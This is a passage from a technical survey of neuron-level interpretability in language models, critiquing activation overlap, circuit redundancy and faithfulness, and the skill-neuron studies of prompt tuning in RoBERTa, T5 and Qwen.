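There is also a statistical explanation for why searches produce gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, point out that the usual search minimises −log P(a|q), where q is the prompt and a is the desired answer. Nothing in this quantity favours readable text. With OPT's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, and hardly any are English. Even if gibberish is no better on average, the best prompt in such a large set is very likely to be gibberish. They propose minimising −log P(a|q) − log P(q) instead, which penalises improbable text. This was not enough when the search started from random tokens, but their sampling method, which starts from a plausible question, produced much more fluent prompts with only slightly lower confidence in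 the answer.

If this is right, the success of gibberish doesn't require a special mechanism for unnatural language. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) also weakens the idea that gibberish has a special advantage. It reports that natural prompts containing worked examples, once parts of them are deleted, can match or beat the unnatural prompts found by earlier searches. Neither result concerns neurons, so neither explains the low overlap in OPT.

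The separate-pathways reading is most plausible for continuous prompts, which had some of the lowest overlap with English and by far the most typical neurons. They are also hard to put into words. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), replacing each vector with its nearest token loses the whole performance gain. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe soft prompts in fluent English, and the descriptions kept an average of 32% of the original performance. So at least part of what a soft prompt does can be described in words. It is still unknown whether the rest depends on different neurons, because the later studies of evil twins and garbled text used only prompts made of real tokens.

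## Why overlap and behaviour can come apart

In OPT, the overlap between an English prompt and a gibberish one hardly predicted whether the model would answer both in the same way. This is less surprising given that a feed-forward block's output depends on which neurons fire, how strongly they fire and the vector each one contributes, while an activation pattern records only which neurons fire.

### Three small networks

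Suppose a network has a single output, the sum of each neuron's activation times its output weight. An output above zero means "great" and an output below zero means "terrible". The table shows three such networks, each run on two prompts.

| Network | Activations, first prompt | Activations, second prompt | Output weights | Outputs | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | +1, −1 | 2 and −2 | 1 |
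| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | +1, +1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 | thirty neurons at 1, then 1, 0 | thirty neurons at 1, then 0, 1 | thirty at 0.1, then +5, −5 | 8 and −2 | 0.94 |

In network 1, both prompts activate both neurons, so the patterns are identical, but the outputs are 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 3 = −2. In network 2, the prompts share no active neurons, yet the outputs match because the two neurons have the same weight.

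In network 3, thirty neurons fire on every input and add 3 to the output under either prompt. Each prompt also activates one neuron of its own, and those two neurons determine the answer. The Jaccard overlap is 30/32. A baseline that accounts for neurons that always fire would correct this case, since it predicts all 30 shared neurons, but it would not help with the other two networks.

### Activation strength

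Using activation strengths instead of applying a threshold helps only partly. In network 1, the cosine between the raw activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 6/10, or 0.6, and the generalised Jaccard score is 2/6, or 0.33, so both measures show a difference. But if the second neuron's output weight were +1 instead of −1, both prompts would give an output of 4 with the same activations as before. Any score calculated from activations alone would therefore be the same for both versions of the network, even though the prompts produce matching behaviour in only one of them.

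There is some evidence that activation strength matters in real models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) looked at seven GPT-2 neurons that each respond to several kinds of text. Most of them had a different average activation for each kind, with limited overlap between the ranges. If a neuron's activation is typically 1 for film reviews and 3 for news reports, a threshold of zero counts it as active for both and ignores the difference. The paper's finding doesn't show that later layers use such differences, though.

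### Redundant neurons

Network 2 is an extreme case of redundancy. Su and colleagues suspected that redundancy was why overlap predicted transfer less well in larger models. Much of the evidence for redundancy comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a part of the model that can produce a behaviour on its own, usually a set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with the connections between them.

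Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that work out who receives something in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John are at a shop and John hands some milk to somebody, the model should predict "Mary" as the next word. They found two circuits that each scored 100% on this task with every other connection removed. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. They describe this as close to chance. The overlap is tiny, but it is about twice the chance level, since random selections of the same sizes from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections would share about 46.

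It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. The search deliberately penalised overlap, and a network with only 4% of its connections may work differently from the full one. Removing only the first circuit lowered accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing, even though the remaining network contained 93% of the second circuit. If the second circuit were a true backup, it should have taken over. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal or some of the other connections interfere.

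In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found similar redundancy among individual neurons. In three small models, changing the activations of 12 neurons could shift the answer to a two-step question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a question about *The Lion King*. This worked in 28 cases, and in 17 of them two groups with no neurons in common could each shift the answer. Finding two such groups was much more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was higher (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative.

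Redundancy also appears in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such networks and found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same redundancy in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Neurons with several unrelated uses

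Two prompts can also activate the same neuron for different reasons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this is about films") than it has neurons by having features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this hypothesis in small trained networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still gives it as the explanation for polysemantic neurons.

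Four neurons are enough to show how this works. There are six ways to choose a pair from four neurons, so let each of six features activate a different pair, with an activation of 1 in each neuron. A later neuron can detect the feature assigned to neurons 1 and 2 by calculating

ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

This gives 1 when that feature is present and 0 when any one of the other five is. Each neuron now responds to three unrelated features, so the patterns for features 1–2 and 1–3 share one of the three neurons active in either, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

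Overlap becomes more misleading when two features are present at once. An input containing the features for neurons 1–2 and 3–4 activates all four neurons, and so does an input containing the features for neurons 1–3 and 2–4. The two inputs overlap completely but share no features. The network can't distinguish them either, so this arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together.

A neuron can be necessary for an answer without carrying any information about it. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Any two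 of these questions would therefore share the neurons, so overlap among them can't show whether the neurons are specific to capitals, to two-option questions or to nothing in particular.

### Wording and position

Some neurons respond to features that have little to do with a task. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and, like most overlap studies, recorded only whether each neuron was active.

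In the lower half of the layers, they found neurons that respond to between one and five particular tokens, usually variants of the same word, regardless of the preceding text. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 of these neurons. In over 80% of cases, the neuron's output points away from the token that triggered it, which suggests that the neuron helps remove the current word from the residual stream.

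A token-triggered neuron fires at its token's position, so it mainly affects overlap when a researcher records activations from two prompts at the same word. For example, two templates that end in "of" would share any neurons that respond to "of" if activations were recorded at the last word. Su and colleagues recorded activations at the mask token for every RoBERTa prompt, so a neuron triggered by that token would be in every activation pattern. This might help explain why activation in RoBERTa's lower layers was similar for all tasks, although Voita and colleagues didn't test RoBERTa.

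Other neurons fire depending on a token's position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire only in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover all 2,048. Two prompts compared at their eighth token would activate the same neurons among these ten, whatever the prompts were about.

Many neurons were also dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. They made up over 70% of some layers in the largest model. Two prompts can't share a dead neuron, but counting dead neurons makes the overlap expected by chance look too low. If 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and each prompt activates 100 of the other 300, unrelated patterns would share about 33 neurons, not the 10 expected when all 1,000 are counted.

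OPT-350m, one of the two models that Kervadec and colleagues used, is an exception. It has positional neurons but no dead ones, and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens in the same way. Voita and colleagues attribute this to a small difference in how its layers normalise their vectors. Kervadec and colleagues found much the same results in both models, so token-triggered neurons are unlikely to be the main explanation.

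### Reverse inference

Brain researchers often see activity in a brain region and conclude that a particular mental process is under way, because earlier studies found the region active during that process. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference. It is logically invalid unless the region is active only during that process. Concluding that a model is doing sentiment analysis because certain neurons are active is an inference of the same form.

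An invalid inference can still provide evidence. Write T for "the prompt engages the task" and O for "overlap is high". By Bayes' rule,

P(T | O) = P(O | T) P(T) / [P(O | T) P(T) + P(O | not T) P(not T)]

Suppose a researcher compares new prompts with a known sentiment prompt. High overlap occurs in 90% of cases in which the new prompt engages sentiment analysis and in 45% of cases in which it doesn't. If the researcher starts out at 50%, high overlap raises the probability to

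0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.67

The probability that a high-overlap prompt switches on the behaviour depends on the 45% as much as on the 90%. If only 5% of the other prompts had high overlap, the probability would be 95%. It also depends on the prior. With the original rates and a prior of 10%, high overlap would raise the probability to only 18%.

Poldrack estimated these rates for Broca's area, which researchers commonly associate with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. If the probability of language processing is 50% beforehand, activity in the region raises it to 69%. Smaller regions were more selective. Activity in a cube 4 mm wide multiplied the odds of language processing by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide.

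Although a neuron is a far smaller unit than a brain region, it isn't safe to assume that neurons are very selective, because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Ideally, overlap studies would report how often unrelated prompts reach the same overlap, but most give averages or correlations instead.

### Circuit overlap and faithfulness

For circuits, there is a direct way to check whether overlap means doing the same work. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit carries activations from a different input. For example, the model might read "The keys on the cabinet" while all the connections outside the circuit carry activations from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" to "is", the circuit is enough for the task.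 The score is

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is performance with only the circuit intact, b is the model's normal performance and b′ is its performance on the altered input. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

One study found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. If two tasks depend on the same mechanism, each circuit should work for the other task. The Jaccard overlap between two circuits' components correlated strongly (0.86) with their faithfulness on each other's tasks. However, three of the tasks were versions of one numerical task, and two were about countries and their capitals, so much of the correlation may come from the contrast between near-identical tasks and unrelated ones.

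Moderate overlap poorly predicted whether one circuit could perform another's task. The circuit for naming the country that a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The difference arose partly because the category circuit was much larger, which a one-sided overlap score would have shown.

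Hanna and colleagues put more weight on which connections the circuits share than on how many. The connection from the input to the first feed-forward block is often crucial, and a circuit without it can fail no matter how closely it otherwise resembles a working one. A count of shared connections gives this connection the same weight as any other.

Overlap can also understate how well one task's circuit performs another task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out a sum in words could also solve sums reasonably well, although the circuits for the two tasks didn't overlap much. They suggest that a few shared connections account for most of this ability. In Qwen3-8B, transfer from the spelling circuits fell when they kept only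 as many connections as each task needed, so surplus connections may partly explain the transfer.

Faithfulness is a better test than overlap, but it has problems too. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a circuit can score well by leaving out the parts of the model that work against the right answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants of what people would call the same task, and found that circuits from one variant often didn't work on the other.

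### Similar activations and similar functions

There is also a mathematical reason why activations can differ while behaviour stays the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers and no activation function, in which the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to QW₁x but leaves the output the same for every input, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. They prove that, unless the weights are constrained further, the similarity between two inputs' activations can be almost anything.

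ReLU networks allow less freedom, but still enough to distort overlap. One can add neurons with output weights of zero, or replace a neuron with several copies that share its original output weight. Neither change affects the output. If two prompts share one neuron and each has one of its own, their Jaccard overlap is 1/3. Replacing the shared neuron with ten copies raises it to 10/12, or 0.83. (Thresholding does have one advantage here. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number changes its activation but not whether it fires.)

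Braun and colleagues adjusted an image classifier's weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on the training set.

These constructions show that a mismatch between overlap and behaviour is possible, not that training usually produces one. In the linear networks, the solutions that best tolerate noise in the weights have activation similarities that follow from the training data. The image classifier's activations also reflected its task before the researchers altered it. Overlap may therefore be more reliable in ordinary trained models than these constructions suggest, though the researchers didn't study language models.

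Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that similar representations guarantee similar function, but mostly because they define the terms differently. They call two representations similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks, and by function they mean what an ideal predictor could do with that information. Braun and colleagues instead look at what a network does with its actual output weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to activation overlap, because the threshold discards information. In network 1, for example, the threshold makes (3, 1) and (1, 3) indistinguishable.

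### When overlap is still useful

Overlap is easy to measure because it needs only one run of the model per input, with no labels, gradients or interventions. Voita and colleagues used a single GPU to record which neurons were active in a model with 66 billion parameters. Someone with thousands of prompts to compare therefore has good reason to start with overlap and save the more demanding tests for the promising pairs.

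Measuring overlap can also rule things out. In a ReLU model, a neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to its layer's output. If two prompts share no active neurons in a layer, then no neuron in that layer contributes to the output under both prompts, at least at the position the researcher measured.

Low overlap can be informative in other models too. With the rates from the sentiment example, it would occur in 10% of cases in which the prompt engages the task and 55% of cases in which it doesn't, so observing it would lower the probability that the prompt engages the task from 50% to 15%. That is a larger change than high overlap produces. But this calculation assumes that prompts for the same task nearly always have high overlap, and redundancy could easily make that false.

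Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give some evidence both for and against using overlap to infer shared behaviour. They compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, they overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks, and removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. When the circuits consisted of neurons, there was almost no overlap between most tasks, and removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another's. Overlap therefore correctly indicated how specific the circuits were to their tasks. However, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, so the circuits for two examples of the same task could easily have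 little in common.

Poldrack regards reverse inference as imperfect but useful, and overlap seems to be too, provided that researchers calibrate it. They could collect pairs of prompts for which they already know whether both engage the task, measure how often pairs of each kind exceed a given overlap, and check those rates on new pairs. Counting only the most relevant neurons may help, as it did when Wang and colleagues restricted the measure to skill neurons.

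The calibration would hold only for the kinds of prompts in the collection. In OPT, for example, a threshold that worked well for pairs of gibberish prompts would be nearly useless for comparing gibberish with English.

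## Skill neurons: adding noise to neurons that predict a label

Calculating an overlap rate doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether the shared neurons affect the answer. Wang and colleagues added noise to neurons and measured how far accuracy fell. They used RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, and seven English classification tasks: three in sentiment analysis, two in natural language inference and two in topic classification. Testing every neuron separately would have taken too much computing time, so they ranked the neurons by how well each one predicts the correct label and added noise to them in that order.

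### The predictivity score

For a task with two labels, such as positive and negative reviews, the ranking works like this:

1. Train a soft prompt of 127 vectors on the task.
2. At each of the 127 prompt positions, average the neuron's activation over the training set. This average is the cut-off.
3. Run the model on the validation set (labelled examples kept out of training). If the neuron's activation is above the cut-off, count that as a prediction of "positive", and otherwise as "negative". Record the share of correct predictions.
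4. If that share is below 50%, reverse the predictions. A neuron that is right 20% of the time scores 80%, because low activation can be as informative as high activation.
5. Keep the score from the best position. Repeat all of this with five separately trained prompts and average the results.

If accⱼ is the accuracy at position j, then

predictivity = average over five prompts of [ maxⱼ max(accⱼ, 1 − accⱼ) ]

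Skill neurons are the neurons with the highest predictivity. Wang and colleagues split a task with three labels into two subtasks (for example, entailment against contradiction, and neutral against the rest) and take the same number of neurons from each.

The cut-off for this score is the neuron's own average activation, whereas an activation pattern uses zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 2 for positive reviews and about 1 for negative ones. It predicts the label almost perfectly, but an activation pattern would contain a 1 for it every time. The score also measures information about the answer, while the overlap between two prompts is supposed to reflect the task.

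On SST-2, the best neuron reached 91.6%, and the full model with its tuned prompt reached 91.8%. Choosing and scoring neurons on the same validation sentences favours lucky ones, but SST-2 has 13,470 such sentences, so luck could hardly add more than a point. On the other four tasks with two labels, the best neuron also came within half a point of the full model. The two topic tasks are very easy because each keeps only two labels, such as business and sports. On Tweet, which sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral, a small classifier using the best neuron for each part reached 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the full model.

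A neuron that predicts sentiment as accurately as the whole model doesn't necessarily compute the sentiment itself. Every earlier layer contributes to its input, so its activation may reflect sentiment information that those layers have already computed. Predictiveness also depends on token position. Wang and colleagues found hardly any highly predictive neurons when they used activations on the words of the review instead of on the soft prompt.

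### Adding noise

For the intervention, they add noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to each selected neuron's activation. They start with the most predictive neurons and work down the ranking, measuring accuracy as the share of noisy neurons grows. As a control, they repeat this with the neurons in random order.

On Tweet, accuracy fell much faster when noise was added to neurons in order of predictivity than in random order, and the other six tasks gave similar results. Rankings from the other two sentiment tasks, SST-2 and IMDB, also lowered accuracy on Tweet far more than random order did. To compare every pair of tasks, the paper measured the area between the accuracy curve for the source task's ranking and the curve for random order. The areas were largest when the two tasks were of the same type. However, the paper reports the areas as z-scores,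 which give each source's distance from the average for that target, so the results show which rankings lowered accuracy most but not by how much.

This is better evidence than an overlap rate, because the model does the task worse when these neurons stop working normally. It supports the claim that they help produce the behaviour. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, since the same noise doesn't disturb every neuron equally. If εᵢ is the noise on neuron i and vᵢ is the neuron's value, the layer's output changes by ε₁v₁ + ε₂v₂ + …, and the expected squared length of this change is

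0.1² × (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + …)

Neurons with long value vectors therefore create a larger disturbance, whatever their activation. The instructions for *Skill Neuron* (2022), the code that Wang and colleagues published, describe the control as the same number of random neurons and don't mention matching them by vector length or layer. If predictive neurons tend to have longer vectors, or to be in layers where noise does more harm, some of the gap is unrelated to predicting the label.

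Noise of a fixed size also removes more information from some neurons than from others. If a neuron's activation is 0.1 for negative reviews and 0.2 for positive ones, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide most of the difference. The same noise would hide very little of the variation in a neuron whose activation ranges from 1 to 3.

Earlier work on image networks seemed to contradict the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that units responding mainly to one class of image were no more important than others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation between selectivity and importance was even negative (−0.428). They measured selectivity as

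(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. Wang and colleagues tried this index in RoBERTa and found that disturbing the most selective neurons did no more damage than disturbing random ones, while their own ranking did much more. They conclude that the disagreement comes from the definition. That can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which is closer to predictivity. But it does show that neurons can look specialised by one reasonable measure and still be no more important than random ones.

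### Keeping 2% of the neurons

The noise test checks whether the model needs its skill neurons. To test whether those neurons are enough on their own, Wang and colleagues kept only the top 2% of neurons active in the upper nine layers and fixed the other 98% at their average activations. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector for every input, so they could merge the fixed neurons into the offset b₂. This removed a third of the model's parameters and made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

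| Task | Full model | 2% of neurons active |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| IMDB | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| Tweet | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | 76.8% | 70.0% |
| QNLI | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| AG News | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| DBpedia | 99.7% | 99.0% |

The losses are surprisingly small, especially outside the two inference tasks (MNLI and QNLI), but the bottom three layers and all the attention heads were intact, so the remaining 2% of neurons did not produce these results alone. The paper describes the results as prompt tuning on pruned models, and the code allows further training after pruning, so the soft prompt had probably adapted to the missing neurons. A prompt trained for a smaller network may affect that network differently than the original prompt would.

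The test also doesn't include a comparison with a random 2% of neurons. Soft prompts can steer even untrained networks, so a random selection might do quite well once a prompt has been trained for it. The test therefore shows that a few upper-layer neurons can support the task with a suitable prompt, but not that they were sufficient for the original prompt or that they work better than randomly chosen ones.

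### Did the prompts create these neurons?

Prompt tuning might have created the predictive neurons rather than revealed them. To check, Wang and colleagues looked for predictive neurons using random vectors and human-written prompts, neither of which is trained on the task. They also tried random prompts in a copy of RoBERTa with random weights.

| Task | Guessing | Untrained model | Random prompt | Written prompt | Tuned prompt |
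|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 58.0% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 92.0% |
| Tweet | 33.3% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 48.6% | 56.0% |
| MNLI | 33.3% | 32.2% | 39.8% | 40.5% | 74.7% |
| QNLI | 50.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| AG News | 50.0% | 62.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| DBpedia | 50.0% | 60.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The 52.8% for SST-2 is hardly evidence of anything. The score subtracts any accuracy below 50% from 100% and takes the highest result across 127 positions, so even a neuron with no information about sentiment would score about 51% on a validation set of that size. The 78.1% with a random prompt is far above 51% and must come from pretraining.

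The other tasks differ a good deal. For topics, nearly all of the accuracy above guessing already appears with random prompts, while for MNLI most of it appears only with a tuned prompt. On Tweet, pretraining made no difference without tuning. The untrained model got exactly the same score in all five Tweet trials, which suggests that the classifier gave the most common label every time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons most likely arise in pretraining. That is true of the neurons' weights, which prompt tuning can't change. But how well a neuron's activation predicts the label also depends on its input vector, which a tuned prompt changes. They don't report whether the same neurons rank highest under random and tuned prompts, which would have helped to test this conclusion.

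Their other experiment is more convincing. They adapted RoBERTa without a soft prompt, using two methods that leave the neurons' weights fixed. One adds small trainable layers called adapters, and the other, BitFit, trains only the model's bias terms. Adding noise to the neurons they had ranked with soft prompts again hurt performance more than adding it to random neurons. The model therefore depends on these neurons for the task even without the prompt that identified them. This supports the idea that the neurons originate in pretraining, but it also means that the soft prompt isn't the only way to engage them.

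Wang and colleagues also tested whether skill neurons only help the model produce particular words, such as "positive" and "negative". When they replaced the label words with random ones, the neurons' rankings hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 between different choices of words. The label words are therefore very unlikely to explain the ranking as a whole. However, the correlation covers all the neurons, so it could be high even if the order of the top few changed.

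They also argue that skill neurons don't just respond to sentiment words in the text. As evidence, they list the vocabulary items most and least associated with the best SST-2 neuron, and say these don't convey sentiment. This is debatable, because the bottom of the lists includes "sham", "bogus", "unnatural", "repression" and "abusers", most of which seem fairly negative.

### Overlap among skill neurons

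Su and colleagues included all neurons in the top layers when they used overlap to predict prompt transfer. Wang and colleagues suspected that neurons irrelevant to the task were adding noise to the measure, so they counted only the 20% of neurons that were most predictive on the target task. The average rank correlation between overlap and transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

A fifth of RoBERTa-base's neurons is about 7,400, so the improvement doesn't depend on isolating a few neurons. It may partly come from the layers involved, because predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, where activation is more specific to the task. The measure also takes more work, because ranking the neurons requires labelled data and tuned prompts before anyone can calculate an overlap.

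Task type may again explain the improvement, since the restricted measure could be better only at recognising a task's type. If same-type prompts always transferred best, a measure that recorded only whether two tasks shared a type would average 0.73 on these seven tasks (0.83 for each sentiment target and 0.65 for each of the others), about the same as skill neurons. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the restricted measure predicts transfer within a type.

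Wang and colleagues also select neurons and measure their overlap under different conditions. They select neurons by their activation at the soft-prompt positions while the model reads labelled sentences, but according to the *Skill Neuron* instructions, they measure overlap at the mask position with an empty input. A neuron chosen because it separates positive from negative reviews therefore affects the overlap according to whether it fires when there is no review.

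### Adversarial data

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the analysis on RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5-base. For each of eight datasets, they used one soft prompt published by Su and colleagues and trained four more, each 100 vectors long. In T5, they looked only at the encoder, which reads the input. They set neurons to zero instead of adding noise, because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's and noise of the same size would have affected the two models differently.

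In both models, zeroing between 1% and 15% of the neurons, starting with the most predictive, lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on adding noise or on using RoBERTa. The neurons were also zeroed layer by layer, which should remove most of the concern about where the random neurons are. Zeroing random neurons did less harm in T5, probably because many of the neurons were already inactive.

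They then tested the prompts on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model without changing their meaning, for instance by adding typos or replacing words with synonyms.

| Task | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, original | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (paraphrase) | 87.1% | 37.2% | 88.7% | 59.2% |
| QNLI (inference) | 90.4% | 45.1% | 92.4% | 60.1% |
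| SST-2 (sentiment) | 98.7% | 45.3% | 94.0% | 45.4% |

T5's predictivity scores on the original and adversarial versions of a task had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.84, compared with −0.01 to 0.07 for RoBERTa. Zeroing the neurons that were predictive on one version also hurt T5's performance on the other more than zeroing random neurons did, but this wasn't the case for RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps activating the same skill neurons on adversarial data.

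The models clearly differ, but the link to robustness is weaker than it looks. In the adversarial version of QQP, 59% of the examples have the same label, so T5's accuracy of 59.2% is what it would get by always giving that label. This leaves QNLI as the only task on which T5 clearly did better than guessing. T5's correlations are higher in general, which Ackermann and Ohmer attribute to neurons that are always inactive and so always rank low, though the gap remained after they adjusted for this. They also note that the attacks were designed against BERT and RoBERTa models, which may be why T5 did better.

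The direction of causation is also uncertain. If a skill neuron only tracks the answer the model is about to give, it will stop predicting the correct label whenever an attack makes the model answer wrongly. The drop in the neuron's accuracy would then be a result of the attack's success, not the reason for it.

On the adversarial data, nearly every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. This is partly because predictivity can't fall below 50%, while RoBERTa's accuracy was below 50% on all three tasks. But Ackermann and Ohmer got the same result without reversing the predictions, and conclude that some neurons may predict the label without the model relying on them. Choosing the best of 100 positions probably also contributed. With 150 examples, for instance, a neuron with random predictions would score about 60% at its best position.

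### Harder tasks and a newer model

The original method needs a label for the model to predict. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the label with a "helper metric", which can be any number that describes an example, such as its category or how badly the model did on it. They trained 20 soft-prompt vectors for a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, then correlated each neuron's activation at each prompt position with the metric. Each position in Qwen can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so they put the soft prompt after the instruction, where it can attend to the text.

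They tried three tasks. The first used questions and answers written by GPT-4 that involved either spatial reasoning or metaphor, and some neurons had clearly different activations for the two. The second was HANS, an inference dataset built to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words. The ten neurons most related to this shortcut had correlations of at least 0.43, well above that of the typical neuron, although a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variation.

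The third was multiple-choice arithmetic, with the model's error on each question as the helper metric. For one highly correlated neuron, the ten questions with the lowest activation were all multiplications that could be answered from the last digit alone. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, which can be enough to identify the right option. This pattern wasn't specified in advance, so it shows how examining predictive neurons can lead to new hypotheses.

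This finding doesn't show that Qwen uses the shortcut. The neuron could respond to some other property of these questions, such as numbers ending in 0, and the model might do the multiplication another way. Zhao and colleagues didn't disturb any neurons, and they describe their findings as correlational. A next step would be to switch off the neuron and check whether accuracy falls only on questions with the shortcut.

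### Predictive neurons and neurons the model uses

The neurons that best predict a label may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ways of ranking neurons, by which it means the coordinates of a multilingual BERT model's token vectors. The ranking that was best for predicting grammatical properties from a few neurons was among the worst for changing the model's output.

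The kind of intervention also made a large difference. Setting 50 coordinates related to Spanish gender to zero produced errors on 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 towards their average for the other gender produced errors on 49%, and in 37% of cases the model predicted the same word with a different gender. With zeroing alone, researchers would have wrongly concluded that these coordinates hardly mattered.

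A more recent paper, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result for individual coordinates of attention-head outputs in five Qwen and Gemma models. It ranked the coordinates by how much information they carry about the task and by the effect of removing them, and the two rankings had the same top coordinate in only one model. Detectors based on a single coordinate also did worse than chance on new data in three of the five models, including two where they had been almost perfect on the original data. These coordinates aren't feed-forward neurons, but the same could easily happen to skill neurons, so it would be worth testing them on new datasets.

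Even when a group of predictive neurons affects the output, other groups might have the same effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) identified nine feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict whether the model will answer trivia questions wrongly. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. But across three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69.

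Wang and colleagues' noise test has the same limitation. It shows that the model relies more on the highly ranked neurons as a group than on a random group of the same size. It doesn't show which of those neurons matter, and adding noise to a different group might have impaired the model as much.

The noise test also doesn't show that the soft prompt switches these neurons on, because the tuned prompt is present throughout the main test and the neurons also matter in models adapted without one. To test the prompt's role, a researcher could pair the same film review with a sentiment prompt and then a topic prompt, adding the same noise to the sentiment neurons each time. If the noise changes the answer about sentiment but not the answer about topic, the model's reliance on those neurons depends on the prompt.

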